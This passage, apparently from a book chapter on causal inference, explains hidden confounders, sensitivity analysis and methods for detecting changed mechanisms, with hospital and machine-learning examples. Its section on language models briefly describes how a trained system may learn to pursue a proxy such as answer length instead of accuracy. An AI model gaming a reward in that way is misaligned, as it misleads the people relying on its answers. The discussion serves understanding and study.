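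Hidden confounders are harder to redescribe. In the example with general health, patients who happen to receive a dose of 1 have an average response of 0.6, but patients whom a doctor assigns to that dose average 0.2. No rule that sets the response from the dose and independent noise can produce both averages, so any adequate description must include either a common cause of dose and response or noise terms that depend on each other.

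The main reply to the redescription argument is that different kinds of violation need different repairs. When a mechanism has changed, we can often refit that part of the model and leave the rest alone. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) emphasises this advantage of causal models. Refitting works less well for a new variable that continues to vary. If half of all stops at 50 km/h are on ice, a refitted model will predict a stopping distance of 56 metres, which is much too long for dry roads and dangerously short for icy ones, so the car needs a way to measure friction. For an interaction between known variables, the builders need cases that combine them, but no new measurement. For a hidden confounder, they can run a randomised trial or try to bound the bias. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, show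 that a judgement about the most that the omitted variables could explain is enough to set such bounds.

In an example from Bareinboim and Pearl, the right correction depends on how two populations differ. Suppose that a trial in Los Angeles finds that a treatment helps 20% of younger people and 60% of older people. If half the population is older, it helps 40% overall. If three quarters of New Yorkers are older and the cities differ in no other way, it will help 50% of them. Now suppose instead that the same percentages apply to people with weak and strong language skills. These skills are correlated with age but have no effect of their own, and the cities differ only in the skills people have at each age. The treatment will then help 40% of New Yorkers too, and correcting for language skills would introduce an error.

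SAIL-ON provides some evidence against the reply. Its researchers sorted novelties into eight types, including new objects, new relations and new goals. In *Introduction to open-world AI*, Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) report that several teams built agents that could identify a novelty's type, but that this did not significantly improve the agents' ability to adapt. However, the eight types do not correspond to places in a causal model, so this result is only weak evidence about whether it would help to know that a particular mechanism had changed.

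The programme also had trouble keeping its types separate. Molineaux and colleagues report that the types were supposed to be mutually exclusive, but *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) says that some novelties fitted more than one type and were assigned to the one that fitted best. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* treats biased dice in Monopoly as a new class of object, although it says it is unclear whether they are one. Molineaux and colleagues wrote formal tests for all eight types, but acknowledge that their language leaves "wiggle room" because it can describe the same change in different ways.

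The four causal kinds are distinct once we fix the list of variables, and we can choose between lists by comparing the repairs that each one allows. If the car can measure friction, treating ice as a new variable is useful. If it cannot, its builders may do better to treat winter as a change of mechanism and refit the model each year. For a given list, data can sometimes show whether the mechanism has changed. Rabel and colleagues point out that it must have changed if two settings share a range of input values and the outcomes at those values differ. Stopping distances on dry and icy roads differ at the same speeds, so the rule from speed to distance has changed. Once friction is on the list, the two settings share no combinations of speed and friction, so the data provide no evidence of a change.

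The number of kinds therefore has no significance of its own. A detector that catches three of the four kinds does not necessarily catch three quarters of all violations, and results for one kind may not carry over between benchmarks. In Ray's image tests, for instance, a blurred photograph represents a new variable and one with inverted brightness represents a changed mechanism, but he could have swapped these labels without changing the images. A longer list of kinds would not solve the problem. Boult and colleagues argue that any theory that generates novelties from a fixed set of transformations must be incomplete, because those transformations define a closed world. The formal language of Molineaux and colleagues can generate infinitely many changes to an environment, but only those it can express.

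## Hidden confounders

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded cause of two or more recorded variables. It can exaggerate the effect of one of these variables on another, mask it, or make it appear reversed. In the earlier example, patients' general health accounted for two thirds of a drug's apparent effect. A confounder can also account for all of an apparent effect.

### A drug that does nothing

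Suppose that a drug has no effect at all. Let U be the severity of a patient's illness, with mean 0 and variance 1, which the hospital does not record. Doctors give sicker patients higher doses, and sicker patients also improve more, because they have further to recover. The mechanisms are

X = 0.775U + a

Y = 0.775U + b

where a and b are independent normal noise, each with variance 0.4. Dose X and response Y then have variance 0.775² + 0.4 = 1, and their correlation is 0.775² = 0.6, allowing for rounding. These are the same figures as in the model where the drug works, Y = 0.6X + e. Since all the variables are normal, the two joint distributions are identical, so the records cannot show which hospital they came from.

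Patients who received a dose of 2 have an average severity of 0.775 × 2 = 1.55, so their average response is 0.775 × 1.55 = 1.2. The dose model correctly predicts this. But if a doctor gives a dose of 2 to patients chosen at random, their average severity is 0, and so is their average response.

Both answers are averages over the confounder, here called Z, but with different weights:

P(Y | X = x) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z | X = x)

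P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The sign Σ means a sum over all values of z. To predict the response of a patient who happened to receive dose x, we weight the response at each severity by how common that severity is among patients on that dose. To predict the result of setting the dose, we weight by how common each severity is among all patients. A hospital that recorded severity could calculate both averages from its records if there were no other confounders.

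### When the confounder's distribution shifts

A confounder can also spoil predictions when nobody intervenes on the dose. Suppose the hospital opens an emergency department and the average severity of its patients rises by 1. Patients on dose x will have an average response of 0.6x + 0.31, so the model's predictions will be 0.31 too low. If the hospital instead starts admitting only patients of similar severity, so that the variance of U falls to 0.25, the slope will fall from 0.6 to 0.27. In both cases, doctors choose doses and patients recover by the same rules as before.

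*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to correct for such shifts. The method needs either data from several sources or a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about the confounder, as family income does about socio-economic status. A neural network learns to estimate the probability that a case belongs to each of several hidden classes. A separate predictor then learns the outcome for each class, and the model averages their predictions, weighted by those probabilities. At deployment, the method uses only the new inputs to estimate how common each class has become, and adjusts the weights to match.

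In one test, the model predicted whether people had a job, and the hidden variable was whether they had a disability. One of the two groups made up 5% of the training data and 95% of the test data. Suppose someone's recorded features gave a 10% probability of belonging to this group in training. After the shift, the same features give a probability of 98%. If the predictors for each group put the chance of having a job at 30% for this group and 80% for the other, the combined prediction falls from 75% to 31%.

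This works only if the confounder has a limited number of values, all those that occur at deployment also occurred in training, and the proxy distinguishes the classes. Within each class, inputs and outcomes must keep the same joint distribution, and the proxy must be unrelated to the inputs. Each class must also have some inputs for which its probability is at least η, a number above one half. Prashant and colleagues prove that the proxy and inputs then determine the class probabilities, up to the names of the classes, with an error of order (1 − η)/(2η − 1). This is 0 when η is 1 and 0.125 when η is 0.9. When η is 0.6 it is 2, which is too large to be informative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. They argue that η approaches 1 as the number of informative features grows.

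On artificial data with two possible outcomes, the method was 90% accurate after the shift, while the best competing method reached 52%, barely better than guessing. The gains on US census data were smaller. The method predicted long commutes with 66% accuracy, compared with 56% for the best competing methods. For employment, it reached 70.9% against 70.2%, a difference within the variation between runs.

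The researchers knew the confounder in every test, because they chose a recorded variable, such as age or state of residence, and hid it from the model. Someone looking for a proxy must also have a confounder in mind, so the confounder is a known unknown. The version that uses several data sources requires less knowledge, because the builders only have to know that the sources differ.

Later work relaxes some conditions on proxies. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) allows for values of the confounder that the proxy cannot distinguish, provided that the training sources differ in the right way. A proxy can also become unreliable. In simulations in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026), including a proxy reduced errors when the hidden cause shifted, but increased them when the proxy itself became too noisy.

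### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. A less accurate program learned rules that people could read, and one of them assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

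In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the model's predictions to decide whom to admit might therefore have sent them home.

Some invented figures show how large the error could be. Suppose that pneumonia patients with asthma have a 5% risk of death in intensive care and a 25% risk at home. If 95% of them receive intensive care, their risk is 6%, below the 11% average in the records that Caruana and colleagues studied. If a hospital relies on the 6% figure and sends 90% of patients with asthma home, their risk will rise to 23%.

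Intensive care is a consequence of asthma, not a cause of it, so strictly speaking it does not confound asthma and death. The error still has the same form as in the averaging formula for P(Y | X), with the type of care as Z. The model's prediction depends on how often asthmatic patients receive each type of care, and using the model would change those frequencies.

The researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing one coefficient. They could have repaired the neural networks too, for instance by retraining them without data from asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowered the risk and recommended sending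 them home.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the records with a more accurate kind of readable model, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds the results. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

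A standard accuracy test would not have exposed the asthma problem, because the pattern also held in the test records. The researchers found it because they could read the rule and knew enough medicine to be surprised by it. They might have accepted an equally misleading rule that sounded plausible.

### Randomised trials

The most direct remedy for confounding is a randomised trial. *Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) notes that random assignment deals with unmeasured factors as well as measured ones, so it works even against confounders nobody has thought of.

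A trial of the useless drug could be small. With 100 patients and random doses of variance 1, the estimated slope would have a standard error of about 0.1. The true slope is 0, so an estimate near 0.6 would be almost impossible.

In a randomized trial, patients must take the doses they are assigned, and the result may not apply to people unlike those in the trial. Many trials are also too expensive or unethical to run. To learn the risk asthmatic patients face without treatment, a hospital would have to randomly choose some of them to send home. Caruana (2017) says in a talk that collecting such data would be unethical.

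When a trial has covered some places or patients, researchers can compare its results with ordinary records from others. *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (2026) develops a test of whether a treatment's estimated effect is the same in both, among people with the same recorded characteristics. A difference may be due to confounding or to the treatment working better in some places. Comparing several trials with one another can help check whether the effect varies by place.

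### How strong would a confounder have to be?

Without a trial, researchers can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to explain a result. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, cites an example from 1959, when Jerome Cornfield and colleagues examined the finding that smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers.

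Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that some hidden trait, such as a gene, multiplies the risk of cancer by r. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have the trait, smokers' relative risk will be

(1 + p₁(r − 1)) / (1 + p₀(r − 1))

This ratio cannot exceed p₁/p₀, however large r is, so the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. The ratio also cannot exceed r, so the trait must multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine. Few doctors would expect to have overlooked such a trait.

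*The impossible confounder*, a study of COVID-19 vaccines, uses a weaker condition: that the product of the two ratios is at least the observed relative risk. A trait that was three times as common among smokers and tripled their risk would meet this condition for smoking, since 3 × 3 = 9, but could produce a relative risk of at most 1.8.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, give a formula for straight-line models such as the dose model. Let R²(X) be the share of the variance in dose that the confounder explains, and R²(Y) the share it explains of the variance in response that remains after accounting for dose. The error in the slope is then

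√( R²(Y) × R²(X) / (1 − R²(X)) ) × s(Y)/s(X)

where s(Y) is the standard deviation of responses around the line and s(X) is that of the doses. In the example of the useless drug, severity explains 60% of the variance in dose. It reduces the remaining variance in response from 0.64 to 0.4, so R²(Y) is 0.24/0.64 = 37.5%. The error is √(0.375 × 0.6/0.4) × 0.8 = 0.6, which is the whole of the apparent effect.

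An analyst who doesn't know about severity cannot do this calculation, but can work out the "robustness value", the share of variance that a confounder would have to explain in both dose and response to eliminate the effect. For the dose model it is 52%, so a confounder that explains less than 52% of the variance in each could not eliminate the effect. Severity explains less than 52% of the variance in response, but it still eliminates the effect because it explains enough of the variance in dose, more than 52%.

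Collecting more records does not make a result more robust to confounding. With 10,000 records, the slope of 0.6 is 75 standard errors from zero, but the robustness value is about 52% whether there are 100 records or a million.

The calculation covers all confounders together, including ones nobody has thought of, but it doesn't show whether confounders that strong exist. According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), using such measures usually requires judging directly how large a bias is plausible. Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate this with a study of Darfur, which found that people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of favourable attitudes to peace. A critic might suspect that people in village centres were both more exposed to the attacks and more peaceable. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there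 would have to raise the score by about 0.4 to explain the result. Someone who knows the villages can judge whether an effect that large is credible.

Researchers have been slow to adopt these methods. In the 2017 issues of three leading political science journals, Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 papers that set out a strategy for inferring causes without a randomised experiment. Only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

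A single number can also mislead when a treatment has several outcomes. Frazier, Heng and Zhou (2026), in *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies*, point out that each outcome may have its own confounders, or one confounder may affect some outcomes more than others. For instance, wealth might strongly affect patients' diet but hardly their hearing.

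### Comparing hospitals

Sensitivity analysis examines how a hidden confounder could affect a result. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) instead tests whether one is present, using records from several environments, such as different hospitals.

Suppose many hospitals prescribe the useless drug by the same rule, but some have sicker patients. If a hospital's patients are sicker by 1 on average, their doses will be 0.775 higher on average, and patients on any given dose will respond 0.31 better. One patient's dose will therefore help predict the response of another patient at the same hospital, even when we know the second patient's own dose. If the drug worked as in the causal model, and hospitals differed only in how much of it they prescribed, the first patient's dose would not improve the prediction.

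The test assumes that mechanisms vary independently across hospitals. If hospitals that prescribe high doses also have better nurses, the test may report a confounder that does not exist. The test also requires the prescribing rule or the confounder's distribution to differ between hospitals, so it would miss a confounder that acted identically everywhere.

In simulations, the test detected confounders more often when they were stronger and when there were more environments. Karlsson and Krijthe also used real data on American twin births, with states as the environments, and simulated a treatment and an outcome. Detection became harder as they adjusted for more of the known confounders. The test was less likely to detect the last confounder when there were five in total than when there were three.

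*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) presents a more powerful version. It fits one model of treatment and one of outcome in each environment, then checks whether their parameters vary together. In the hospital example, both the average dose and the response at a given dose rise with severity, so the parameters would be correlated. On the twin data, the new test detected confounders more often than the old one. But it raised too many false alarms when the true relations were curved and the models assumed straight lines. Karlsson and Krijthe call it "not a silver bullet", because a positive result may mean that there is a confounder or that the mechanisms do not vary independently.

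These tests can detect a confounder that has been present since the first record, which an anomaly detector at a single hospital could not do in the dose example. Researchers can use them without guessing what the confounder is, but they must collect comparable records from many places.

### Confounding in language models' training data

A language model learns to predict the next word in text, but the people who wrote the text usually knew things they left out. A doctor's note may mention a high dose and a good recovery but not how ill the patient was. A programmer may have written unusual code because the computer had little memory. AI researchers disagree about whether such hidden variables make language models dangerous or only less capable.

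Hidden confounders are arguably a safety problem. By the averaging formula, a model's predictions average over unstated circumstances in proportion to how common they were in the training text, so more text from the same sources will not correct the predictions for a setting with different proportions. The problem is worse when people use the model to make decisions. Raising a dose on the model's recommendation is an intervention, but the doctors in the notes chose doses for their own reasons. The model's own output can cause similar errors. If it wrongly writes that a scan shows a fracture, it may continue as though the author had seen the scan.

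Confounding can also distort a system's goals. Suppose developers train a system to write answers that people rate highly, and careful writers tend to give answers that are longer and more accurate. The system may learn to aim for length. It could then be very good at producing long answers, whether or not they were accurate, and a more capable system would be even better at it.

Researchers who see confounding as only a capability problem reply that it makes models less useful, so developers will want to fix it anyway. They also argue that a model badly confused about causes would struggle to carry out a dangerous plan. They add that the training text includes the results of randomised trials and many explanations of confounding, and that people, too, learn much of what they know about causes by reading. A large model can also infer some hidden circumstances from context, such as the kind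 of website a passage came from.

These replies are convincing for many factual errors, but they don't cover cases like the two hospitals with identical records. Even a model that had learned the theory of confounding perfectly could not determine from those records whether the drug worked. Commercial pressure won't always expose the problem either. In the pneumonia project, the researchers considered the most accurate models too risky to use.

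Developers now also train language models by trial and error, for example by having them write and run programs. This gives a model evidence about the effects of its own actions, so it can correct confounded beliefs about programming. Trial and error helps much less with medical treatments and other actions that are too dangerous to try at random. If the scores used in training are confounded with what the developers want, it may also reinforce the wrong goal. Confounding is therefore mainly a capability problem when it affects beliefs the model can safely test, but a safety problem when it affects the model's goals or decisions that could do serious harm.

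## Changed causal mechanisms

A model can include every relevant variable and the right causal arrows and still fail if a mechanism it learned changes after training. For instance, a hospital may switch to a tablet that releases a drug more slowly, so each dose has less effect than the model predicts.

When there are no hidden confounders, the joint distribution of all the variables is the product of their mechanisms:

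P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | PA₁) × … × P(Vₙ | PAₙ)

A mechanism change replaces one or more of these factors and leaves the causal diagram unchanged. The dose model has two factors: P(X), which describes how doctors choose doses, and P(Y | X), which describes how patients respond. The new tablet changes only P(Y | X).

### Do mechanisms change one at a time?

Schölkopf and colleagues state a principle of independent causal mechanisms. It says that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same, which is the autonomy described earlier, and that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. They add the "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only some of the mechanisms. The economist Trygve Haavelmo made a similar assumption in the 1940s.

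The argument for the principle is that there is no reason for separate processes, such as the placement of weather stations and the effect of altitude on temperature, to be coordinated. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) also notes a practical argument, that learning seems infeasible if a distribution can shift arbitrarily.

Changes are sparse only if we split the joint distribution in the causal direction. If the average dose rises by 1 and patients respond as before, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. If we instead split the distribution into P(Y) and P(X | Y), both factors change. The average response rises by 0.6, and the average dose among patients with response y goes from 0.6y to 0.6y + 0.64. The 2022 paper infers causal direction from this difference by counting how many factors change between environments under each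 candidate diagram.

Whether a change is sparse also depends on the choice of variables. Moving a lamp changes one physical quantity but nearly every pixel of a photograph, so the change would not be sparse in a model whose variables are pixels.

The assumption that mechanisms can change separately often fails when people or organisms react to a change. If doctors halve their doses, some patients may take two tablets, so a new prescribing rule also changes how patients respond to a prescribed dose. Disabling one gene can cause others to compensate. In *Modularity*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues against several authors who hold that all causal systems have separately changeable parts. Sparsity can also fail when one event changes many mechanisms, as when a hospital merger alters prescribing, nursing and record-keeping in the same week.

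The part of the principle about information is even weaker. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) treats it as a separate principle and argues that it is not always useful, because similar things share causal properties. For example, a pharmacist who learns how one antibiotic works also learns something about related antibiotics.

I think we should treat the assumption as a default that fits some systems better than others. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) builds this into a model by giving each mechanism its own probability of changing in a new setting, from 0 if it never changes to 1 if it always does.

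### A drug whose effect reverses

Suppose the rule linking dose X to response Y changes from Y = 0.6X + e to Y = −0.6X + e. As we saw earlier, doses and responses each keep their old distribution, so a hospital that monitors them separately will not detect the change.

A more promising approach is to monitor the old model's errors. After the change, the error is

Y − 0.6X = −1.2X + e

and its variance rises from 0.64 to 1.2² + 0.64 = 2.08. The standard deviation goes from 0.8 to 1.44. That is a large change, but it is hard to see in one patient. An alarm that goes off when the error exceeds 1.6 will catch 27% of patients under the new rule and 4.6% under the old one. For two bell curves centred on zero, the chance that a random error from the wider one is larger in size is (2/π) × arctan(1.44/0.8), so the AUROC is only 0.68. To catch 95% of the new cases, the hospital would have to accept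 false alarms on 91% of the old ones.

Even the best possible score for a single record has an AUROC of only 0.80. A detector that knew the new rule exactly could compute the ratio of each record's probability under the new rule to its probability under the old one. This ratio is exp(−1.875XY), so the best score is −XY. The AUROC is limited by patients on ordinary doses, whose records are often almost as probable under one rule as under the other. A patient with a dose of 2 and a response of −1.2 is 90 times as probable under the new rule as under the old one. A patient with a dose of 0.2 and a response of −0.12 also lies exactly on the new line, but is only 1.05 times as probable.

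The picture changes when we pool records. The average of XY is 0.6 under the old rule and −0.6 under the new one. The product has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.6²) = 1.17, so over 50 records its average has a standard error of 0.165. The change of 1.2 is about seven standard errors. If the hospital raises an alarm whenever the average falls below zero, its chance of error is the same under either rule:

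| Records in the window | Chance of a wrong verdict |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 20 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0.0001% |

A changed mechanism appears as a pattern across many cases, so a detector that scores them one at a time discards most of the evidence. Pooling cases helps only if the detector measures how response relates to dose, because the average dose and the average response would each look normal even over a million records. The hospital must also record responses promptly, since doses alone don't reveal the change.

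The hospital will treat 50 patients by the wrong rule before the window fills. A partial change takes much longer to detect. If the effect reverses in only one patient in ten, the average of XY falls by 0.12 instead of 1.2, and the hospital needs about 5,000 records for equally strong evidence.

### Finding the mechanism that changed

After a hospital detects a change, it needs to know which part of the model to refit. The method in *Why did the distribution change?* starts from a causal diagram. It pools old and new records, labels them as old or new, and tests whether the label helps to predict each variable once its direct causes are known. In the reversed-drug example, the label does not help to predict the dose but does help to predict the response at a given dose, so the mechanism of the response has changed.

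Which mechanism the test identifies as changed depends on the causal diagram. The joint distribution is symmetrical in dose and response, both before and after the change. If the analyst had drawn the arrow from response to dose, the same test on the same records would therefore identify the doctors' prescribing as the changed mechanism. Counting the changed factors doesn't reveal the arrow's direction either, because exactly one factor changes under each diagram.

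When several mechanisms have changed, the paper also divides the total change in the quantity of interest among them. It replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones in turn and records how much each replacement changes the quantity. Suppose that the average dose of a drug rises from 1 to 2, and the response per unit of dose rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The average response then rises from 0.6 to 1.8. The change in prescribing accounts for 0.6 of this rise if we replace that mechanism first, and 0.9 if we replace it second. The method averages each mechanism's contribution over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. Prescribing gets 0.75 and the drug's effect gets 0.45, which add up to the full rise of 1.2.

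The researchers applied this to 30,718 records from the 1994 US census to find out why more men than women earned over $50,000, treating men and women as the two settings. Nearly all of the difference came from the mechanism that links education to occupation, and almost none from the mechanism that links education and occupation to income. The analysis used only these three variables, and the researchers had to choose the direction of the causal arrows from their own knowledge.

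*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) describes using this approach to monitor machine-learning systems, for example by replacing this week's mechanisms with last week's.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) presents a method for finding causes without a causal diagram. The method searches data from several environments for sets of variables that predict an outcome by the same rule in all of them. It reports as causes the variables that appear in every such set. If the tests use a 5% significance level, the chance of reporting any false cause is at most 5%.

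This guarantee assumes that the outcome's mechanism is the same in every environment, so the method is meant to find causes rather than changed mechanisms. A hospital could still use the idea to detect problems. If the same rule has predicted response from dose for years and then stops working, either the response mechanism has changed or the model is missing a cause.

Whether the test detects the reversal depends on which version is used. Peters and colleagues offer a fast version that fits one line to all the data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. With equal numbers of records from before and after the drug's effect reversed, that line would be flat. The errors would then be the responses themselves, with mean 0 and variance 1 in both periods, so the test would miss the reversal. Their slower version predicts each environment from a line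 fitted to the others. It would easily detect the reversal, because the errors would have more than three times the expected variance.

### Root causes when some variables are hidden

A hidden confounder can make it look as if the wrong mechanism has changed. In the previous section's example, doctors gave higher doses of a useless drug to sicker patients, who also improved more. Suppose the doctors now give sicker patients less, so that X = 0.775U + a becomes X = −0.775U + a. The correlation between dose and response then goes from 0.6 to −0.6. The records look as they would if a working drug had reversed its effect, although patients recover by the same rule as before. Testing for a change in the response given the dose would therefore lead to the false conclusion that the response mechanism had changed.

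*Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this problem. The method uses one dataset from normal operation and one from after a failure. For each variable, it assumes that the variable's mechanism did not change and lets all the others change. It then trains neural networks to reproduce both datasets. The networks are arranged according to the causal diagram, and shared noise represents hidden confounders. If no such model can reproduce both datasets, the variable's mechanism must have changed; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. In the example, a model with a fixed recovery rule and a new prescribing rule fits both datasets, so there is no proof that the response mechanism changed.

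Sometimes the data do prove that a mechanism changed. Suppose that 80% of last year's patients took a high dose and improved, while 80% of this year's took a high dose and did not improve. If patients and their responses were the same in both years, at least 80% of patients would improve on a high dose and at least 80% would not, which is impossible. The response mechanism must therefore have changed, however doctors chose the doses and even if there are hidden confounders.

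The networks never fit perfectly with finite data, so in practice the method ranks variables by how badly the fit fails. Rahman and colleagues tested it on a physical tunnel of lights and sensors whose causal diagram is known. When the true cause was among the recorded variables, the method identified it in 88% of cases, while the best competitor did so in every case. When they hid the cause, the method identified all the variables that the hidden cause directly affected in about 85% of cases, against 73% for the best competitor. On 125 failures in a test version of an online shop, its top-ranked candidate was correct 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the next best method.

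The guarantees rest on the strong assumptions that the analyst knows the causal diagram, or at least the order in which variables can affect one another, and has already separated the normal data from the abnormal. In simulations, adding false arrows and confounders to the diagram made no significant difference, but deleting half of the true ones reduced the success rate from 84–88% to 76%. For the online shop, the researchers supplied only a generic diagram with one hidden variable affecting every service, so the method can work without detailed knowledge.

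The method also assumes that the hidden variables keep their old distribution. If a hospital opens an emergency department and its patients become sicker, both doses and responses will shift, and the method may wrongly report that two mechanisms have changed. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) suggests a way to recognise such cases. If mechanisms change independently and each changes in fewer than half of all comparisons between settings, two variables that keep shifting together probably share a hidden influence. This requires data from many settings, and a hospital facing its first unexpected change has only two, before and after the change.

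### Prediction errors in a world model

The same ideas apply to systems that act. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, given what has happened so far and the action that a system takes. If the world starts to follow different rules, the predictions should get worse. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, turn this into a detector that needs no hand-tuned threshold. (Some other methods recover a system's equations of motion and check those for changes.)

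Their world model summarises each scene in a compressed description. The detector compares the description based on both the history and the current image with three cruder ones, based on the history alone, the image alone, or neither. Writing D for the distance between two descriptions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when they agree), it raises an alarm when

D(both, history) > D(both, neither) − D(both, image)

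The left side measures surprise, or how far the scene differs from what the model predicted from the history. The right side measures how much the image alone improves on knowing nothing. In a familiar world, a well-trained model predicts the scene closely from its history, so the left side is small. After a change, predictions from the history are wrong and the image is harder to interpret, so the left side grows and the right side tends to shrink.

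Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in video games and simulated robots, and then changed the environments. False alarms occurred on at most 1% of steps in the unchanged environments. The detector was nearly perfect at noticing some visible changes, such as cars that had become invisible (an AUROC of at least 0.99), but much worse at others, such as mild image noise in a simulation of a walking robot (0.57). Its results on changed physics also varied widely:

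| Simulation | What changed | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seaquest, a video game | Gravity | 0.95 |
| Two-legged walker | Friction, lower or higher | 0.96, at least 0.99 |
| Pole on a cart | Damping, lower or higher | 0.78, 0.77 |
| Humanoid | Friction, lower or higher | 0.75, 0.85 |
| Four-legged robot | Damping, lower or higher | 0.51, 0.51 |

For the four-legged robot, the detector did no better than chance, and two competing methods scored between 0.41 and 0.49. This is probably because damping, the resistance that slows a movement, alters each step only slightly. The score compares one prediction with one image, so it has the same weakness as a score for a single patient.

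Prediction errors can also rise when no mechanism has changed. In one test, an agent had learned to walk from the left side of a room, through a door, to a goal on the right. The researchers then disabled the goal and counted only contacts with it as truly novel. The novelty detector also raised alarms when the agent looked back through the open door, a view that had always been possible but was rare in training. Its accuracy was 49%. Training the agent from both sides of the door raised accuracy to 91%, but the researchers could do this only because they knew which part of the original environment the agent had missed.

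### Changed biology or different patients?

In the examples so far, the records showed the true dose and response, but real records are often an imprecise summary of what matters. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* that this imprecision can make a changed mechanism impossible to distinguish from an unchanged one, however many records there are.

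Their example has two hospitals and a computer-generated flag for patients at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis die and 20% of the others do. The flag has a 10% error rate at both. The only difference is that 30% of patients have sepsis at the first hospital and 70% at the second.

At the first hospital, 27% of all patients are correctly flagged and 7% are wrongly flagged. The death rate among flagged patients is therefore (0.27 × 0.8 + 0.07 × 0.2)/0.34 = 68%. At the second hospital, it is 77%. Someone comparing flagged patients might conclude from this gap of nearly ten percentage points that sepsis is deadlier at the second hospital, or that the care there is worse.

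We cannot refute that conclusion from the records. A second pair of hospitals, where the flag is always right and the death rates for truly high-risk patients are 68% and 77%, would produce exactly the same records as the first pair if the death rates among unflagged patients also matched. About 340 flagged patients per hospital would usually be enough to detect the gap, but we could not determine its cause from the records of any number of patients. Likewise, whenever a model with one fixed mechanism predicts different outcomes for patients with the same record, we can build another model that treats the record as the patient's true state and attributes the whole difference to the mechanism.

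The same arithmetic applies to one hospital in two different years, and to changes in recording, which Shahin and colleagues exclude from their main model because such changes only add to the ambiguity. Suppose the first hospital keeps the same mix of patients but buys a better test, which wrongly flags 2% of patients without sepsis instead of 10%. The death rate among flagged patients rises from 68% to 77%, although neither the disease nor the care has changed. A detector that monitors outcomes among flagged patients will correctly report a change, but changing the treatment of sepsis in response would not address the cause, which is the new test.

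Agreement between hospitals doesn't prove a shared mechanism either, because differences in care could cancel out within each group of patients with the same record. Shahin and colleagues show that exact cancellation would be a coincidence, so agreement is still some evidence of a shared mechanism. But differences that nearly cancel could leave a gap too small to detect.

Other measurements could help the hospital determine whether the mechanism differs, but more of the same records would not. If every patient at both hospitals had a test that captured everything about their condition relevant to survival, the hospital could compare patients who were alike. Two imperfect tests would also be enough if patients fell into two groups, the tests erred independently of each other and of the outcome, and each test was equally accurate at both hospitals. A study of the flag's accuracy would also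 narrow the possibilities. If it found an error rate of 2%, differences between patients could account for at most 3 of the 10 percentage points, so the mechanism would have to differ. The hospital could not learn that error rate from the original records without assuming that the mechanism was the same.

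## New variables and new interactions

A model can also fail because it omits a factor, or because the factors it includes interact in a way that was not apparent in the training data.

### Constant, ignored or unmeasured

A factor may be missing because it never varied in the training data, like oxygen in the gas-grill example. Suppose the hospital's records have a column M for a second medicine that is 0 for all 10,000 patients. The line Y = 0.6X + cM fits equally well for any value of c, because M is always 0. Training typically leaves c at 0 or at its arbitrary starting value. To estimate c, the hospital needs data from patients who take the medicine.

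In other cases the system records a factor that varies, but the model does not use it. The hospital's pharmacy may list every medicine each patient receives, while the dose model uses only the dose. The builders can fix this by adding a column and retraining the model.

The system may also not measure the factor. If patients buy the second medicine in a supermarket and tell nobody, the hospital's database doesn't show who takes it. The hospital has to start asking patients, or infer from how they respond to treatment that something has changed.

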